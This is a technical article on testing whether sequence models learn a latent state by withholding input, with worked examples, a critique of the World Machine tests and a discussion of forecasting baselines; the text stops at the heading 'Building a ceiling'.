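# Testing whether a sequence model has learned a latent state: inference with and without sensory input

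## What it means for a sequence model to carry a state

A sequence model takes in items one after another and predicts what comes next. The items can be words, sensor readings, video frames or the joint angles of a robot. Most current sequence models are neural networks trained on large numbers of example sequences, and their developers judge them mainly by how accurately they predict.

That score doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. The model may hold an internal description of the situation behind the data, such as where an object is and how fast it is moving, and update it at every step. Or it may have learned a direct rule from the current input to the usual next one. Both kinds of model can score equally well while input keeps arriving, but they differ when it stops. A robot whose camera fails for a second can still reach for a cup if it has kept track of where the cup is,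 but a direct rule has no input to use. Researchers test for this difference by withholding input from a trained model and measuring what it can still predict. How to interpret the result depends on what counts as a state, most of which can be explained with a very small example.

### A rotating point

A point in the plane turns about the origin by the same angle $\theta$ at every time step. Its position has two coordinates, $z_{t,1}$ and $z_{t,2}$, but a model receives only the first. The *observation* is what the model receives from outside at one time step, here $y_t = z_{t,1}$. The *history* is all the observations up to the present, together with any actions. The *latent state* is the quantities that determine how the process will continue and that one observation does not fully show, here the pair of coordinates. The example comes from *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World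 Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026).

A *memoryless map* is a model whose output depends on the current observation alone. No such map can predict the next observation here. One turn of the point gives

$$y_{t+1} = \cos\theta \; y_t - \sin\theta \; z_{t,2}.$$

If the point is on a circle of radius 1 and the current observation is 0.6, the point may be at (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8). With $\theta$ = 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees), the next observation is 0.24 from the first position and 0.86 from the second. A function of the current observation alone returns one value for 0.6, so it must be wrong in at least one case. A bigger network or more training data would not help, because the input does not include the second coordinate. The only exception is when $\sin\theta = 0$ (no turn or a half turn), because the second coordinate then drops out of the formula.

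A *window model*, whose output depends on a fixed number of recent observations, needs just two of them. Turning the point backwards by one step gives $y_{t-1} = \cos\theta \; y_t + \sin\theta \; z_{t,2}$, and solving for the hidden coordinate gives

$$z_{t,2} = \frac{y_{t-1} - \cos\theta \; y_t}{\sin\theta}.$$

The division works whenever $\sin\theta$ is not zero. The two observations then determine both coordinates and every later observation. Adding the forward and backward formulas eliminates the hidden coordinate: $y_{t+1} = 2\cos\theta \; y_t - y_{t-1}$. If the observation before 0.6 was 0.86, the point is above the axis and the next observation will be 0.24.

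Wang and colleagues also ran a noisy version. They set the angle to 0.4 and added a small random disturbance (standard deviation 0.05) to each coordinate at every step and another to each observation. They then trained small neural networks to predict one step ahead, one from the current observation and the other from the last eight. For longer forecasts, each network ran in *open loop*, receiving its own earlier predictions in place of new observations. Their main run gave these mean squared errors:

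| Steps ahead | Memoryless map | Window of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 1.670 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 2.268 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 0.778 | 0.056 |

In two repeat runs, the memoryless map had eight-step forecast errors of 2.602 and 2.537, while the window model had errors of 0.031 and 0.030. Training the window model on eight-step forecasts instead of single steps made little difference (0.053 against 0.056 at sixteen steps), so the improvement came from the extra input rather than the longer training horizon.

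The memoryless error falls at sixteen steps only because a full turn takes $2\pi/0.4$, or about 15.7, steps. The point is almost back where it started, so even a forecast that ignores the hidden coordinate lands closer. The peak at eight steps is also partly an artefact, caused by applying a one-step map eight times. Eight steps are about half a turn, so the true observation is roughly the current one with its sign flipped, and a memoryless map trained for that horizon would do well. The one-step map instead shrinks the forecast a little each time and never flips its sign, so it does worse than a constant forecast of zero, which would score about 1.

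The comparisons at one and four steps are cleaner than the others. In this experiment, the hidden coordinate has a variance of about 1 and enters the next observation with weight $\sin 0.4$. The square of that weight is 0.15, which accounts for most of the one-step error of 0.165. Four steps are about a quarter turn, so the current observation carries almost no information about the observation four steps later, and no memoryless map can reduce the error much below 1.

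Cameras pose the same problem, since one image shows where a thing is but not how fast it moves. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained control models on images of a pole balanced on a cart, then tried to read the velocities from the models' internal vectors. With three frames as input, the reading error for two of the models was about 10 to 11 percent of the error for a baseline with shuffled targets. With one frame it was about 130 percent, so the readings gave no information about velocity.

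### Why a good window is weak evidence

The window model passes easily and may have learned the state, but a model that stores nothing between steps can be equally accurate by computing each prediction anew from the raw observations. The formula $2\cos\theta \; y_t - y_{t-1}$ gives the next observation without computing the second coordinate.

Examining a model's internal activations does not by itself show whether the model carries a state. A common tool is the *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained to read a chosen quantity from those activations. In the rotation, the hidden coordinate is a weighted sum of the last two observations, so a linear probe will recover it perfectly from any vector that merely contains copies of those two numbers.

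Planetary orbits are a less artificial case. A planet's position alone does not determine its path, but two successive positions nearly do. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to continue orbits, and varied how many past positions each model received. With two positions, linear probes recovered the gravitational force from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. With a hundred positions, the $R^2$ for force fell to about 0.9, but probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The models that received more positions also predicted the orbits better.

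Liu and colleagues interpret this as two different world models, one that computes forces and one that fits a curve to past positions and extends it. This distinction may be too sharp, because the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the future just as position and velocity do. The long-window model could therefore hold the same state in other coordinates. The experiment establishes that an observer cannot tell from prediction error which description a model has formed, or whether the model keeps any description from one step to the next.

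### Belief states and predictive states

With noise, two observations no longer determine the hidden coordinate exactly, so the best a model can do is hold a probability distribution over where the point might be. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, call such a distribution over the states of the world a *belief state*. The correct belief state is a *sufficient statistic* for the history, meaning that more detail about past observations or actions would add no information about the current state.

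Their example is a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The other three cells look identical. An agent starts in one of those three, with equal probability, and tries to step east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west; walls stop it at the ends. If it does not find itself at the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second step east, still without the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The observation was the same both times, and the belief moved anyway, because the agent took its earlier belief and its action into account. The rule behind these numbers is

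$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

Here $b$ is the old belief, $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ on arrival. The sum predicts the new state from the old belief and the action, without using the observation. The factor $O$ then corrects this prediction using the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A test that withholds input removes the correction, leaving only the prediction.

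For sequence models, it is convenient to define a belief state without listing the world states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any function of the history that predicts the whole future as well as the history itself does. It must predict the whole future because a summary can be good enough for the next item and still lack something that matters ten items later. The definition does not require the summary to be small. The complete history satisfies it trivially, and in the noiseless rotation so does a window of two. When people ask whether a model has learned a state, they usually mean a compact summary that the model itself carries from step to step.

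State can also be defined without hidden quantities. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, represent it as a set of predictions about future observations from which every other prediction follows. This is called a *predictive state*. For the noiseless rotation, forecasts of the next two observations are enough, because they determine both coordinates.

No fixed window is long enough for their own example. The system has five places in a row. The action "float" moves it one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives 1 if the system was already at that end. The chance of a 1 on reset is 1 right after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and so on down towards 0.2. To forecast this chance exactly, a model must track how many floats have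 passed since the last reset, and a run of floats can be longer than any fixed window.

Yet it is enough to track two predictions, the chance of a 1 if the reset comes now and the chance if it comes after one more float. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 mean that one float has passed, and 0.5 and 0.375 mean two. Updating this pair requires a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues prove that linear rules never need more predictions than there are hidden states in the smallest conventional model, which has five here.

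### Where a state could sit

In a recurrent network, the state is a vector of fixed size, and everything the network retains about the past has to pass through it. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the general form as $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where the new state is computed from the previous state and the new input. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, point out that if a recurrent network predicts the next item as well as possible, its vector must contain all the information about the past that bears on the entire future. This is because a distinction that does not matter now may matter later, and the network cannot recover it once it has been dropped.

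A transformer has no such bottleneck. For each item it has processed, or *token*, it keeps a pair of vectors, a key and a value, and it uses attention to retrieve information from these pairs when processing later tokens. The pairs make up the *key-value cache*, which grows in proportion to the sequence, whereas a recurrent network's memory stays constant (*Key-Value Means*, 2026). The model also computes a vector for each token at every layer. So a belief state could sit in the last vector for the current token, be spread over several layers, or exist nowhere in compact form. A transformer that follows the rotating point could retrieve the previous observation from the cache when needed.

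*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that this last possibility can occur. For some data, a next-token predictor can be perfect even though the vector from which it reads its output is not a belief state. In trained models, that vector may still be a belief state.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write text while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its word choice. The variable moved only between neighbouring values on a ring. A linear probe on the per-token vectors of a small transformer trained on this text predicted the belief about the variable with an $R^2$ of 0.49. But a control model, trained on text where the variable jumped to any other value at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising the current value from recent words, and only the difference of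 0.08 can be evidence that the model learned how the variable moves.

Some designs represent the state in its own vectors. *World Machine* (Nascimento, Simões and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that operates on a sequence of latent state vectors instead of the token embeddings an ordinary transformer uses. Observations enter separately and can be left out.

Removing the input means different things for different architectures. A recurrent network keeps its state when all earlier observations are removed. With a transformer, the tester must either keep the cache, which holds an encoded copy of the entire history, or delete it, which may remove the only place the information was stored.

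### Storing, advancing and using a state

"The model has learned the state" can mean three things. The model may *store* the state, so that a probe can recover the hidden coordinate of the rotating point. It may be able to *advance* the state, rotating the stored position by the right angle at each step without new observations. Or it may *use* the state, so that altering the stored position would change its forecasts or actions. *WorldFoundry* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its definition of a world model, separating inferring a state from observations, simulating it forward, and responding coherently under alternative actions.

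Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured storage, use and advancing separately. They measured storage with probes, and use by the reward the model earned in a control task. To measure advancing, they let the model run its internal state forward under the recorded actions, without observations, and compared the result with the state it would have inferred with observations. They call the agreement latent rollout consistency, where 100 percent is perfect. The score means little without the probes, because a model that encoded every situation as nearly the same vector would also score high.

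The measures disagree even when the experimenter builds the model by hand. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a cart-pole planner an exact copy of the true state and added noise only to the rule that updates it. The probes' $R^2$ stayed at 1 while consistency and reward both fell. When they kept the rule exact and added noise to the encoding of observations instead, consistency collapsed while probe scores, and sometimes reward, stayed high.

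Trained models showed the same gaps. TD-MPC2, which learns from reward, solved the cart-and-pole task from images even though its consistency ten steps ahead was only 29.6 percent, compared with 97.4 percent when it received the true physical quantities. The rest of the system compensated for the poor dynamics. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts trained on reward and planned with the internal dynamics alone, performance dropped sharply. LeWorldModel, which learns without reward, predicted well but performed the task poorly. Given images and the true starting velocities, it reached 99.6 percent consistency at ten steps but earned a reward of only 178, compared with 757 when it received the true physical quantities. Its forecasts did not stay accurate for as long as it takes to swing the pole upright.

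## The World Machine tests: model, data and results

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider needed probes and a control task to separate storing, advancing and using a state. In May 2026, Nascimento and colleagues proposed tests that need only a model's predictions. Each test withholds observations, stored states or both, and measures the resulting prediction error. They designed the tests for World Machine, their own architecture, which has a state that experimenters can save, restore or delete. They consider the tests not meaningful for a standard transformer because a single token does not hold enough information to continue a sequence.

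### A transformer that runs on states

World Machine processes a sequence of *latent world states*, one for each time step, instead of token vectors. In the main experiments, each state is a list of 128 numbers with no preassigned meaning. The model's Core, a stack of transformer blocks, takes the states so far and produces the next one. Small decoder networks then predict sensor values from a state.

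An encoder turns each observation into a vector, which determines how a block scales and shifts the numbers passing through it. A mask records which steps have an observation. At steps without one, the block skips the scaling and shifting and processes the state alone. Missing observations therefore need no placeholder such as zero, which would look the same as a real reading of zero.

After the last block, the Core applies the tanh function, which keeps every number in the state between −1 and 1. Each step's output is the next step's input, so without a limit the numbers can grow until the model breaks down. World Machine represents the order of the steps with ALiBi, a method that adjusts attention scores according to distance. Many transformers instead add a position signal to the vectors. A state from step 99 would then contain information about its position in the sequence, which is awkward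 if the tester wants to restart the model from that state.

### Training when nobody knows the right states

The Core takes states as input, but no states exist before training. A recurrent network avoids this problem by processing a sequence one step at a time and passing each new state to the next step. This is slow because the steps cannot run in parallel.

World Machine uses a procedure called *State Discovery*. Before training starts, the program fills every state of every training sequence with random numbers between −1 and 1. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), the model processes all the steps of a sequence in parallel, as if the stored states were correct. The program then saves the states that the model predicted and uses them as inputs in the next epoch. It moves them along by one place, because the output at step $t$ is the state for step $t+1$. With $j$ counting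 epochs and a hat marking a prediction,

$$ws^{\,j}_{t+1} = \widehat{ws}^{\,j-1}_{t}, \qquad ws^{\,j}_0 = 0.$$

The weights and the stored states improve together. After training, the model runs step by step from the zero vector, like a recurrent network.

The procedure requires the program to store a state for every step of every training sequence, about 600 million numbers for the dataset in these experiments. The model must also pass through each sequence at least a few times before the states become useful, and Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical for massive text datasets.

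The saved states enter the next epoch as fixed data, so an error at a later step cannot propagate back to correct the computation that produced them. Plain State Discovery trains a state to predict the next observation, but does not directly train it to keep information needed ten steps later, as a belief state must.

Some optional parts of the training protocol make up for this. *Sequence breaking* cuts each sequence at random places and processes the segments separately, so the model has to continue from a mid-sequence state without access to the earlier ones. With *fast forward*, the last state of one segment becomes the first state of the next within the same pass. The second segment's errors then propagate back through that one vector, which trains the model to store useful information in it. *Short-time recall* adds decoders that must reproduce nearby past or future observations from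 the current state. The largest version covers five observations in each direction, spaced three steps apart.

The other parts prepare the model for missing input. *Sensory masking* hides a random share of the observations in each batch. *Local mode* switches attention off for randomly chosen segments, so the model can use only the current state and observation. The protocol can also add random noise to the states or the observations.

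### The six tests

Each test sequence has 200 steps. An "encoded" state in the table is one that the model produced earlier, while it was receiving observations.

| Test | Observations supplied | States supplied | Part scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All, as they arrive | Zero vector, then the model's own | Whole sequence |
| Use State | None | Encoded states from the first half | First 100 steps |
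| Prediction | None | The 100 encoded states from the first half, then the model's own | Last 100 steps |
| Prediction Shallow | None | Only the last of those 100 states, then the model's own | Last 100 steps |
| Prediction Local | None | One encoded state, attention off, one step ahead | Not specified |
| Mask Sensory@x | All except a random x percent | Zero vector, then the model's own | Whole sequence |

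Use State tests *state reuse*, which means producing outputs from states encoded earlier, with no new observations. Prediction tests open-loop forecasting with the earlier states still available. Prediction Shallow tests *single-state continuation*, in which the model must continue from one stored state after the tester has removed everything before it. Nascimento and colleagues consider Prediction Shallow the most important of their tests because the computation required for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, and a model that can continue from one state can discard everything earlier.

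Mask Sensory@100 removes every observation. The model starts from the zero vector and receives no input that differs between sequences, so its output is the same for all of them. Its error is therefore a *no-information floor*, the error of a predictor with no information about the particular sequence. If a model has a lower error when it continues from a stored state, that state must have supplied information about the sequence.

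However, the floor depends on what the model outputs without observations. The best constant output is the average over all sequences, but a model that was never trained without observations may produce something much worse, which would make its floor easy to beat. Mask Sensory@100 also covers the whole sequence, while the prediction tests cover only the second half, so the two errors are not exactly comparable.

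### What the data hide

Nascimento and colleagues tested the model on synthetic data of their own, called Toy1D. An object moves along a line, and three numbers describe it: position, velocity and acceleration. At every step the generator multiplies these by a fixed matrix $F$ and adds a driving input $u_i$:

$$x_{i+1} = F x_i + u_i, \qquad F = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

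The matrix shown here uses a time step of 1, as in the experiments. The generator clips velocity and acceleration between −1 and 1 but does not limit position. It produces 10,000 sequences of 1,000 steps and cuts them into pieces of 200 steps. That should give 50,000 pieces, although the paper reports 40,000. Training uses 60 percent of the pieces, and validation and testing use 20 percent each.

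The model has to predict the position and a two-number "measurement", and it receives only the measurement. How much this leaves hidden is the main thing to know about the dataset, and the published formula does not settle it:

$$s_i = \tanh(H x_i).$$

Here $H$ is a matrix of random numbers with two rows and two columns, which the generator fixes once for each dataset. It cannot multiply a state with three components. The natural reading is that $H$ acts on position and velocity alone. A random matrix of this kind almost always has an inverse, and so does tanh, which gives

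$$\begin{bmatrix} \text{position} \\ \text{velocity} \end{bmatrix} = H^{-1}\,\tanh^{-1}(s_i).$$

On this reading, one measurement gives both the position and the velocity, unlike in the rotating-point example, where a single observation left the second coordinate undetermined. Apart from the driving input, the next position is the current position plus the velocity plus half the acceleration, so a memoryless map would lack only the acceleration term. It could do well on the Normal test without carrying anything from one step to the next. Nascimento and colleagues note that the measurement can be very similar to the position, as it is in their example.

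If $H$ acts on another pair, such as position and acceleration, velocity is hidden and the Normal test is harder. Either way, a memoryless map cannot pass the tests that remove all observations.

The scaling factor is another hidden quantity. The generator scales each sequence to the range from −1 to 1, so the factor depends on the largest values anywhere in the sequence, including the half that the model has to predict. If the first half stays between −0.4 and 0.4, the second half must reach the limits. The scaling therefore reveals a little about the future, but probably not enough to matter much.

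### A system that is not damped

Nascimento and colleagues describe Toy1D as a damped physical system, meaning one whose swings die away. The matrix does not have that property. The part of it that governs position and velocity is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $1 \pm 0.316i$. Their modulus is $\sqrt{1.1}$, or about 1.05, so a swing grows by about 5 percent per step and doubles in about 15 steps. Over 200 steps it would grow by a factor of nearly 14,000.

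The entry −0.1 acts as a spring, pulling the object back in proportion to its distance from zero. Friction would instead slow the object in proportion to its velocity, making the lower right entry less than 1. Without friction, an object on a spring should oscillate forever with constant amplitude. The growth comes from the coarse time step, since for a step of length $\Delta t$ the modulus is $\sqrt{1 + 0.1\,\Delta t^2}$, which approaches 1 as the step shrinks.

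Clipping limits the growth. With no driving input and zero acceleration, the clipped equations settle into a steady oscillation that reaches about 4 units on either side of zero and repeats roughly every 22 steps. A trajectory that starts far outside this range reaches the same cycle within one swing. Later states therefore retain the timing of the earlier swings but not their size.

Because the swing in Toy1D continues, a stored state that records its timing could in principle help prediction for the whole second half, though how long it actually helps depends on the driving input. In a damped system, the state at step 100 would have almost no influence on position by step 200, so no predictor could use it that late.

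That input is a random sum of square waves and impulses, and the model does not receive it. After step 100 the model can predict new inputs only to the extent that a wave already under way continues, so some of the error, possibly a large part, is impossible to remove. The last row of the matrix carries the acceleration forward unchanged, so any change an input makes to the acceleration lasts until another input alters it or it hits the clipping limit. A lasting change in acceleration of 0.4 moves the centre of the swing by 4 units, which is as far as the undisturbed swing reaches. One such input early in the second half would cause large errors in a forecast that had been perfect until then.

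### Results for three training protocols

In their first experiment, Nascimento and colleagues compared three configurations, with 15 models in each. The Base models used State Discovery alone. The second group added sensory masking, and the third used the complete protocol. Each model in a group had a different random seed, which also changed the dataset and the matrix $H$, so the spread within a group reflects differences in the data as well as in training.

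All three groups did best on the Normal test. The Base models failed when observations were missing, which is unsurprising because they had never trained without them. This failure doesn't show that their states were empty, because a block that has always had an observation to scale and shift its numbers may fail without one even if the state contains everything it needs.

No group did well on Prediction Shallow. The complete protocol improved the score considerably. In the published samples, its forecasts followed the shape of the signal better than the others did, but they still went wrong in the second half. Fast-changing sequences seemed hardest.

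The errors on the other tests were always lower than on Mask Sensory@100. For the models trained with masking, this is fair evidence that the stored states held information about the particular sequence. It is little evidence of this for the Base models, because they were not trained to predict without observations.

The team also scored the forecasts with soft dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two curves in time before comparing them. This is a useful check for a swinging object because a forecast with the right shape but slightly wrong timing can have a large squared error, and soft dynamic time warping penalizes timing errors less. It separated the configurations more clearly but led to similar conclusions, so timing errors alone are unlikely to explain the poor results.

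### The search over 9,600 variants

In the second experiment, Nascimento and colleagues tested which parts of the protocol affect the results. They trained every model with sensory masking, and trained one model for each of the 9,600 combinations of the remaining choices. These were three options for sequence breaking, four for saving the states, two for limiting their size, two for the layout of the blocks, four for noise, five each for recalling the past and the future, and two for local mode.

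A model counted as divergent if its score on any test was not a number or exceeded three times the standard deviation of that score across the variants. By this rule, about 8,065 models (84.01 percent) did not diverge. Almost all the divergent models came from the half of the variants that replaced tanh with a penalty on large state values. About three in ten of these variants diverged, compared with less than 1 percent of the variants that kept tanh.

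To measure the effect of a training choice $A$ on a test score $M$, they defined its *impact* as the difference between two averages:

$$I(M \mid A) = E[M \mid A] - E[M \mid \bar{A}].$$

The first average is over the models trained with the choice, and the second is over those trained without it. Since $M$ is an error, a negative value means the choice helped. Every combination had a counterpart that differed only in $A$, so the models were also compared in pairs with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences tend to fall on one side of zero. Pairs were dropped if either model had diverged.

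Most choices could help on one test and hurt on another, and their effects varied widely with the rest of the configuration. Effects on the Normal and Use State tests were very small. Only removing tanh made every test significantly worse. These differences between tests are a reason to distrust any single score as a measure of how good a model's state is, because a developer who tuned the protocol on the Normal test would learn almost nothing about which choices help a model run from one state.

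Prediction Shallow was again the hardest test and the least correlated with the others, though correlations between tests across the variants were mostly between about 0.7 and 0.9. Use State's correlations with two other tests were near the top of that range. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that Use State and Prediction Shallow might be enough to evaluate a model. That is reasonable for ranking variants of World Machine, but weaker as a claim about what the tests measure, because two different abilities will also rise together if the same training choices improve both.

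The best variant had an error of 0.3804 on Prediction Shallow. It combined sequence breaking and fast forward with noise on the measurements and the largest version of short-time recall in both directions. Its second block took the state from the start of the step as input instead of the measurement. Combining the choices with the best median impacts gave the same configuration plus local mode, which had an error of 0.4161. Each configuration was run only once, so the gap may be noise, and the best variant's error was probably low partly by luck, since it was the lowest of some 8,000 single runs. The team then retrained the best variant for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, and its error fell to 0.3435.

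### How good is 0.3435?

The figure of 0.3435 is hard to interpret on its own because Nascimento and colleagues do not specify whether it is the error for position alone or the sum of the errors for position and measurement. They trained on the sum and say that the tests use the same type of loss. Always guessing zero would give a mean squared error of 0.5 on a sine wave that fills the range from −1 to 1, and 0.33 on a signal that spends equal time at every level in that range. Such a guess might therefore do about as well as the model if the figure covers position alone, but the model may be well ahead if it covers both outputs. They also do not state a floor for this model to compare the figure with.

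They did not compute an *oracle ceiling* either, the best possible score for a predictor that knows the true process and has the same information. Because the inputs are random, even that predictor's error would be above zero, but nobody knows by how much. An error of 0.3435 could be close to the best possible from step 100, or most of it could come from information missing from the state or from errors that build up as the model advances the state.

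A simpler example suggests that random inputs are not the whole explanation. *My First World Machine*, a tutorial from the group's research hub, H.IAAC, at the State University of Campinas, trains a small version of the model on 700 pure sine waves with different frequencies and starting points. Each wave has 100 steps and no driving input. Three consecutive values normally determine a wave's frequency and everything that follows, so an ideal predictor would have no error in the second half. The validation loss fell from 0.379 to 0.008 in 20 epochs, yet Prediction Shallow was among the hardest tests and Normal was the easiest.

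The failure there must come from the model or its training, which took only about half a minute. The task is also hard because small frequency errors add up. If the frequency in the stored state is off by 0.02 radians per step, the forecast is one radian out of phase after 50 steps and hardly better than always guessing zero. A model can therefore hold roughly the right state, advance it by the right kind of rule and still score badly at the end.

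The experiments also lack a comparison with a different model. Nascimento and colleagues write that their experiments "demonstrate capabilities not found in conventional transformers", but they ran no conventional transformer on Toy1D. They did not run an ordinary recurrent network either, which would be the more obvious rival on Prediction Shallow because it always continues from a single state and needs no State Discovery. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison, testing a transformer, a recurrent state-space model, a diffusion model and a neural differential equation on the same six controlled domains, although each model received the full state and had nothing hidden to infer. Without a similar comparison on Toy1D, we can use the results to rank World Machine's training choices against each other, but not to show that its architecture makes a model better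 at carrying a state.

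## What scores to compare a model with

World Machine's error of 0.3435 was hard to interpret because the lowest achievable error on Toy1D is unknown. Published forecasting errors are often hard to interpret too. In SmallWorlds, Li and colleagues report mean squared errors over 90-step forecasts without any baseline. Their transformer has an error of 64.08 for a spinning object and 0.014 for a rolling one. Readers can use these errors to rank models on one task, but they can't tell whether 0.014 is better than the error from predicting that the object stays where it is. On the spinning task, errors even fell as the forecasts got longer, which Li and colleagues attribute to the object coming to rest.

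Weather forecasters distinguish accuracy from skill. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines *accuracy* as the agreement between forecast and truth, and *skill* as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. A test of whether a model carries a state needs several reference forecasts, because each one rules out a different explanation for a good score.

| Reference predictor | What it receives | What a model shows by beating it |
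|---|---|---|
| No-information floor | Nothing about the particular sequence | Its output is more than a generic guess |
| Persistence baseline | The last observation, which it repeats | It does more than copy |
| Memoryless map | The last observation, which it may transform | It uses something besides the last observation |
| Window model | A fixed number of recent observations | It uses something older than the window |
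| Oracle ceiling | The whole history and the true equations | Nothing can beat it on average, so the remaining distance is avoidable error |

### A worked example

A hidden quantity $x$ drifts at random, and a model receives noisy readings $y$ of it:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t.$$

Both noises are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and all the noise terms are independent. Every reference score has an exact value for this process.

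The floor is the mean squared error of always guessing zero, which equals the long-run variance $V$ of $x$. One step multiplies the variance by $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and adds 1, so $V = 0.81V + 1$ and $V = 1/0.19 = 5.263$.

The errors of the other predictors are easier to calculate using *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) gives the textbook rule that the precision after an observation is the precision before it plus the precision of the observation. The precision of $x$ is 0.19 before any observation, and each observation adds 1. The best estimate from one observation therefore has an error of $1/1.19 = 0.840$.

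A predictor with memory starts from its previous estimate instead. If that estimate had error $P$, the error grows to $0.81P + 1$ as $x$ moves on, and the new reading then reduces it. After many steps the error is the same in every cycle, so

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{0.81P + 1} + 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.81P^2 + 1.19P - 1 = 0.$$

The positive solution is $P = 0.597$. This predictor is the Kalman filter, which is optimal for linear processes with Gaussian noise. Its running estimate, a single number, is enough to describe the belief state because the uncertainty around it no longer changes.

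To forecast without new readings, a predictor multiplies its estimate by 0.9 at each step. Each step also multiplies the squared error by 0.81 and adds 1, so after $k$ steps a starting error $P$ becomes

$$E_k = 0.81^k P + \frac{1 - 0.81^k}{0.19}.$$

Persistence repeats the last reading, and its error is $2V(1 - 0.9^k) + 1$. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting the true $x$.

| Predictor | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
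|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero (floor) | 5.263 | 5.263 | 5.263 |
| Persistence | 2.053 | 5.311 | 7.856 |
| Best memoryless map | 1.681 | 3.721 | 4.725 |
| Best window of two | 1.508 | 3.647 | 4.700 |
| Kalman filter (ceiling) | 1.484 | 3.636 | 4.696 |

With recorded data, the tester usually has only readings to score against, which adds 1 to every entry.

### Why a longer forecast can be a weaker test

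The filter's advantage over the memoryless map shrinks from 0.197 at one step ahead to 0.085 at five and 0.030 at ten. This happens because knowledge of the present affects the formula only through $0.81^k P$, which shrinks with every step, while the growing noise is the same for both predictors. If a tester compares the two on the same independent sequences, the average difference reaches twice its standard error after about 130 sequences at one step ahead and about 2,550 at ten.

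On a noisy process that forgets quickly, a longer prediction horizon makes predictors with and without a state harder to tell apart. Even the one-step score is poor evidence of any longer memory, because a predictor with a window of two closes 88 percent of the gap between the memoryless map and the filter.

The remedy is a process whose hidden part still matters at the horizon being scored. If the coefficient is 0.99 instead of 0.9 and the variance of $w$ is 0.01 instead of 1, the hidden quantity moves slowly and its readings are noisy, so averaging many of them helps. At ten steps the floor is 0.503, the best memoryless map has an error of 0.365, the best window of eight has 0.188 and the filter has 0.163. About 20 sequences are now enough to separate the filter from the memoryless map. The rotating point also separates the two, because one reading doesn't reveal its direction of travel.

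### Baselines that are too easy to beat

Persistence is the most common baseline, and it is necessary for slowly changing data. *Transferable Dual-Stream Representations for Mesoscale-Preserving Sea Surface Temperature Downscaling* (2026) warns that a model can have a very low error just by reproducing the previous day's temperatures. But beating persistence is weak evidence of a state. In the first example above, the memoryless map's error is 18 percent lower than that of persistence at one step, 30 percent lower at five and 40 percent lower at ten. The map appears more skillful at longer horizons because persistence gets worse, and by five steps persistence is worse than always guessing zero.

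This also happens with real forecasts. *From Nowcasting to Forecasting* (2026) compares cloud forecasts with a baseline that moves the initial clouds along with the wind. The new models' relative skill increased over the 12-hour forecast as this baseline became less accurate. A rising skill curve therefore doesn't show that a model's state becomes more useful over time.

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, recommended a stronger standard, the best weighted mixture of persistence and the long-run average. Forecasters generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, and this mixture is more accurate than either component alone. In the worked example, the mixture is exactly the best memoryless map.

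How much the mixture matters depends on the data. *Too Rare to Learn* (2026) tested it for one-day ocean forecasts during cyclones in the Bay of Bengal. The mixture put a weight of 0.97 on persistence and had a root mean squared error of 0.0239, compared with 0.0242 for persistence alone and 0.0929 for the seasonal average, so persistence alone was a fair baseline for these forecasts.

A memoryless map can also be too weak a baseline if the tester trains it to predict one step ahead and then applies it repeatedly. In the worked example, this gives an error of 4.109 at five steps, compared with 3.721 for a map fitted to that horizon. This makes the filter's advantage look more than five times as large as it is. The tester should fit the memoryless map and the window model separately for each horizon.

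A baseline must also have the same information as the model. In *World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations*, Anand, Anand and Vishe (2026) trained transformers to predict simulated walking robots whose sensors update at different rates. They measured skill as the share of squared error that a model removes relative to a persistence baseline, which repeats the last reading from before the forecast began. On one robot, skill 50 steps ahead was 0.77 to 0.86 when the model received no new readings during the forecast, and 0.99 or higher when it did. Anand and colleagues point out that giving new readings to the model but not the baseline can push the score towards its maximum.

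### Building a ceiling

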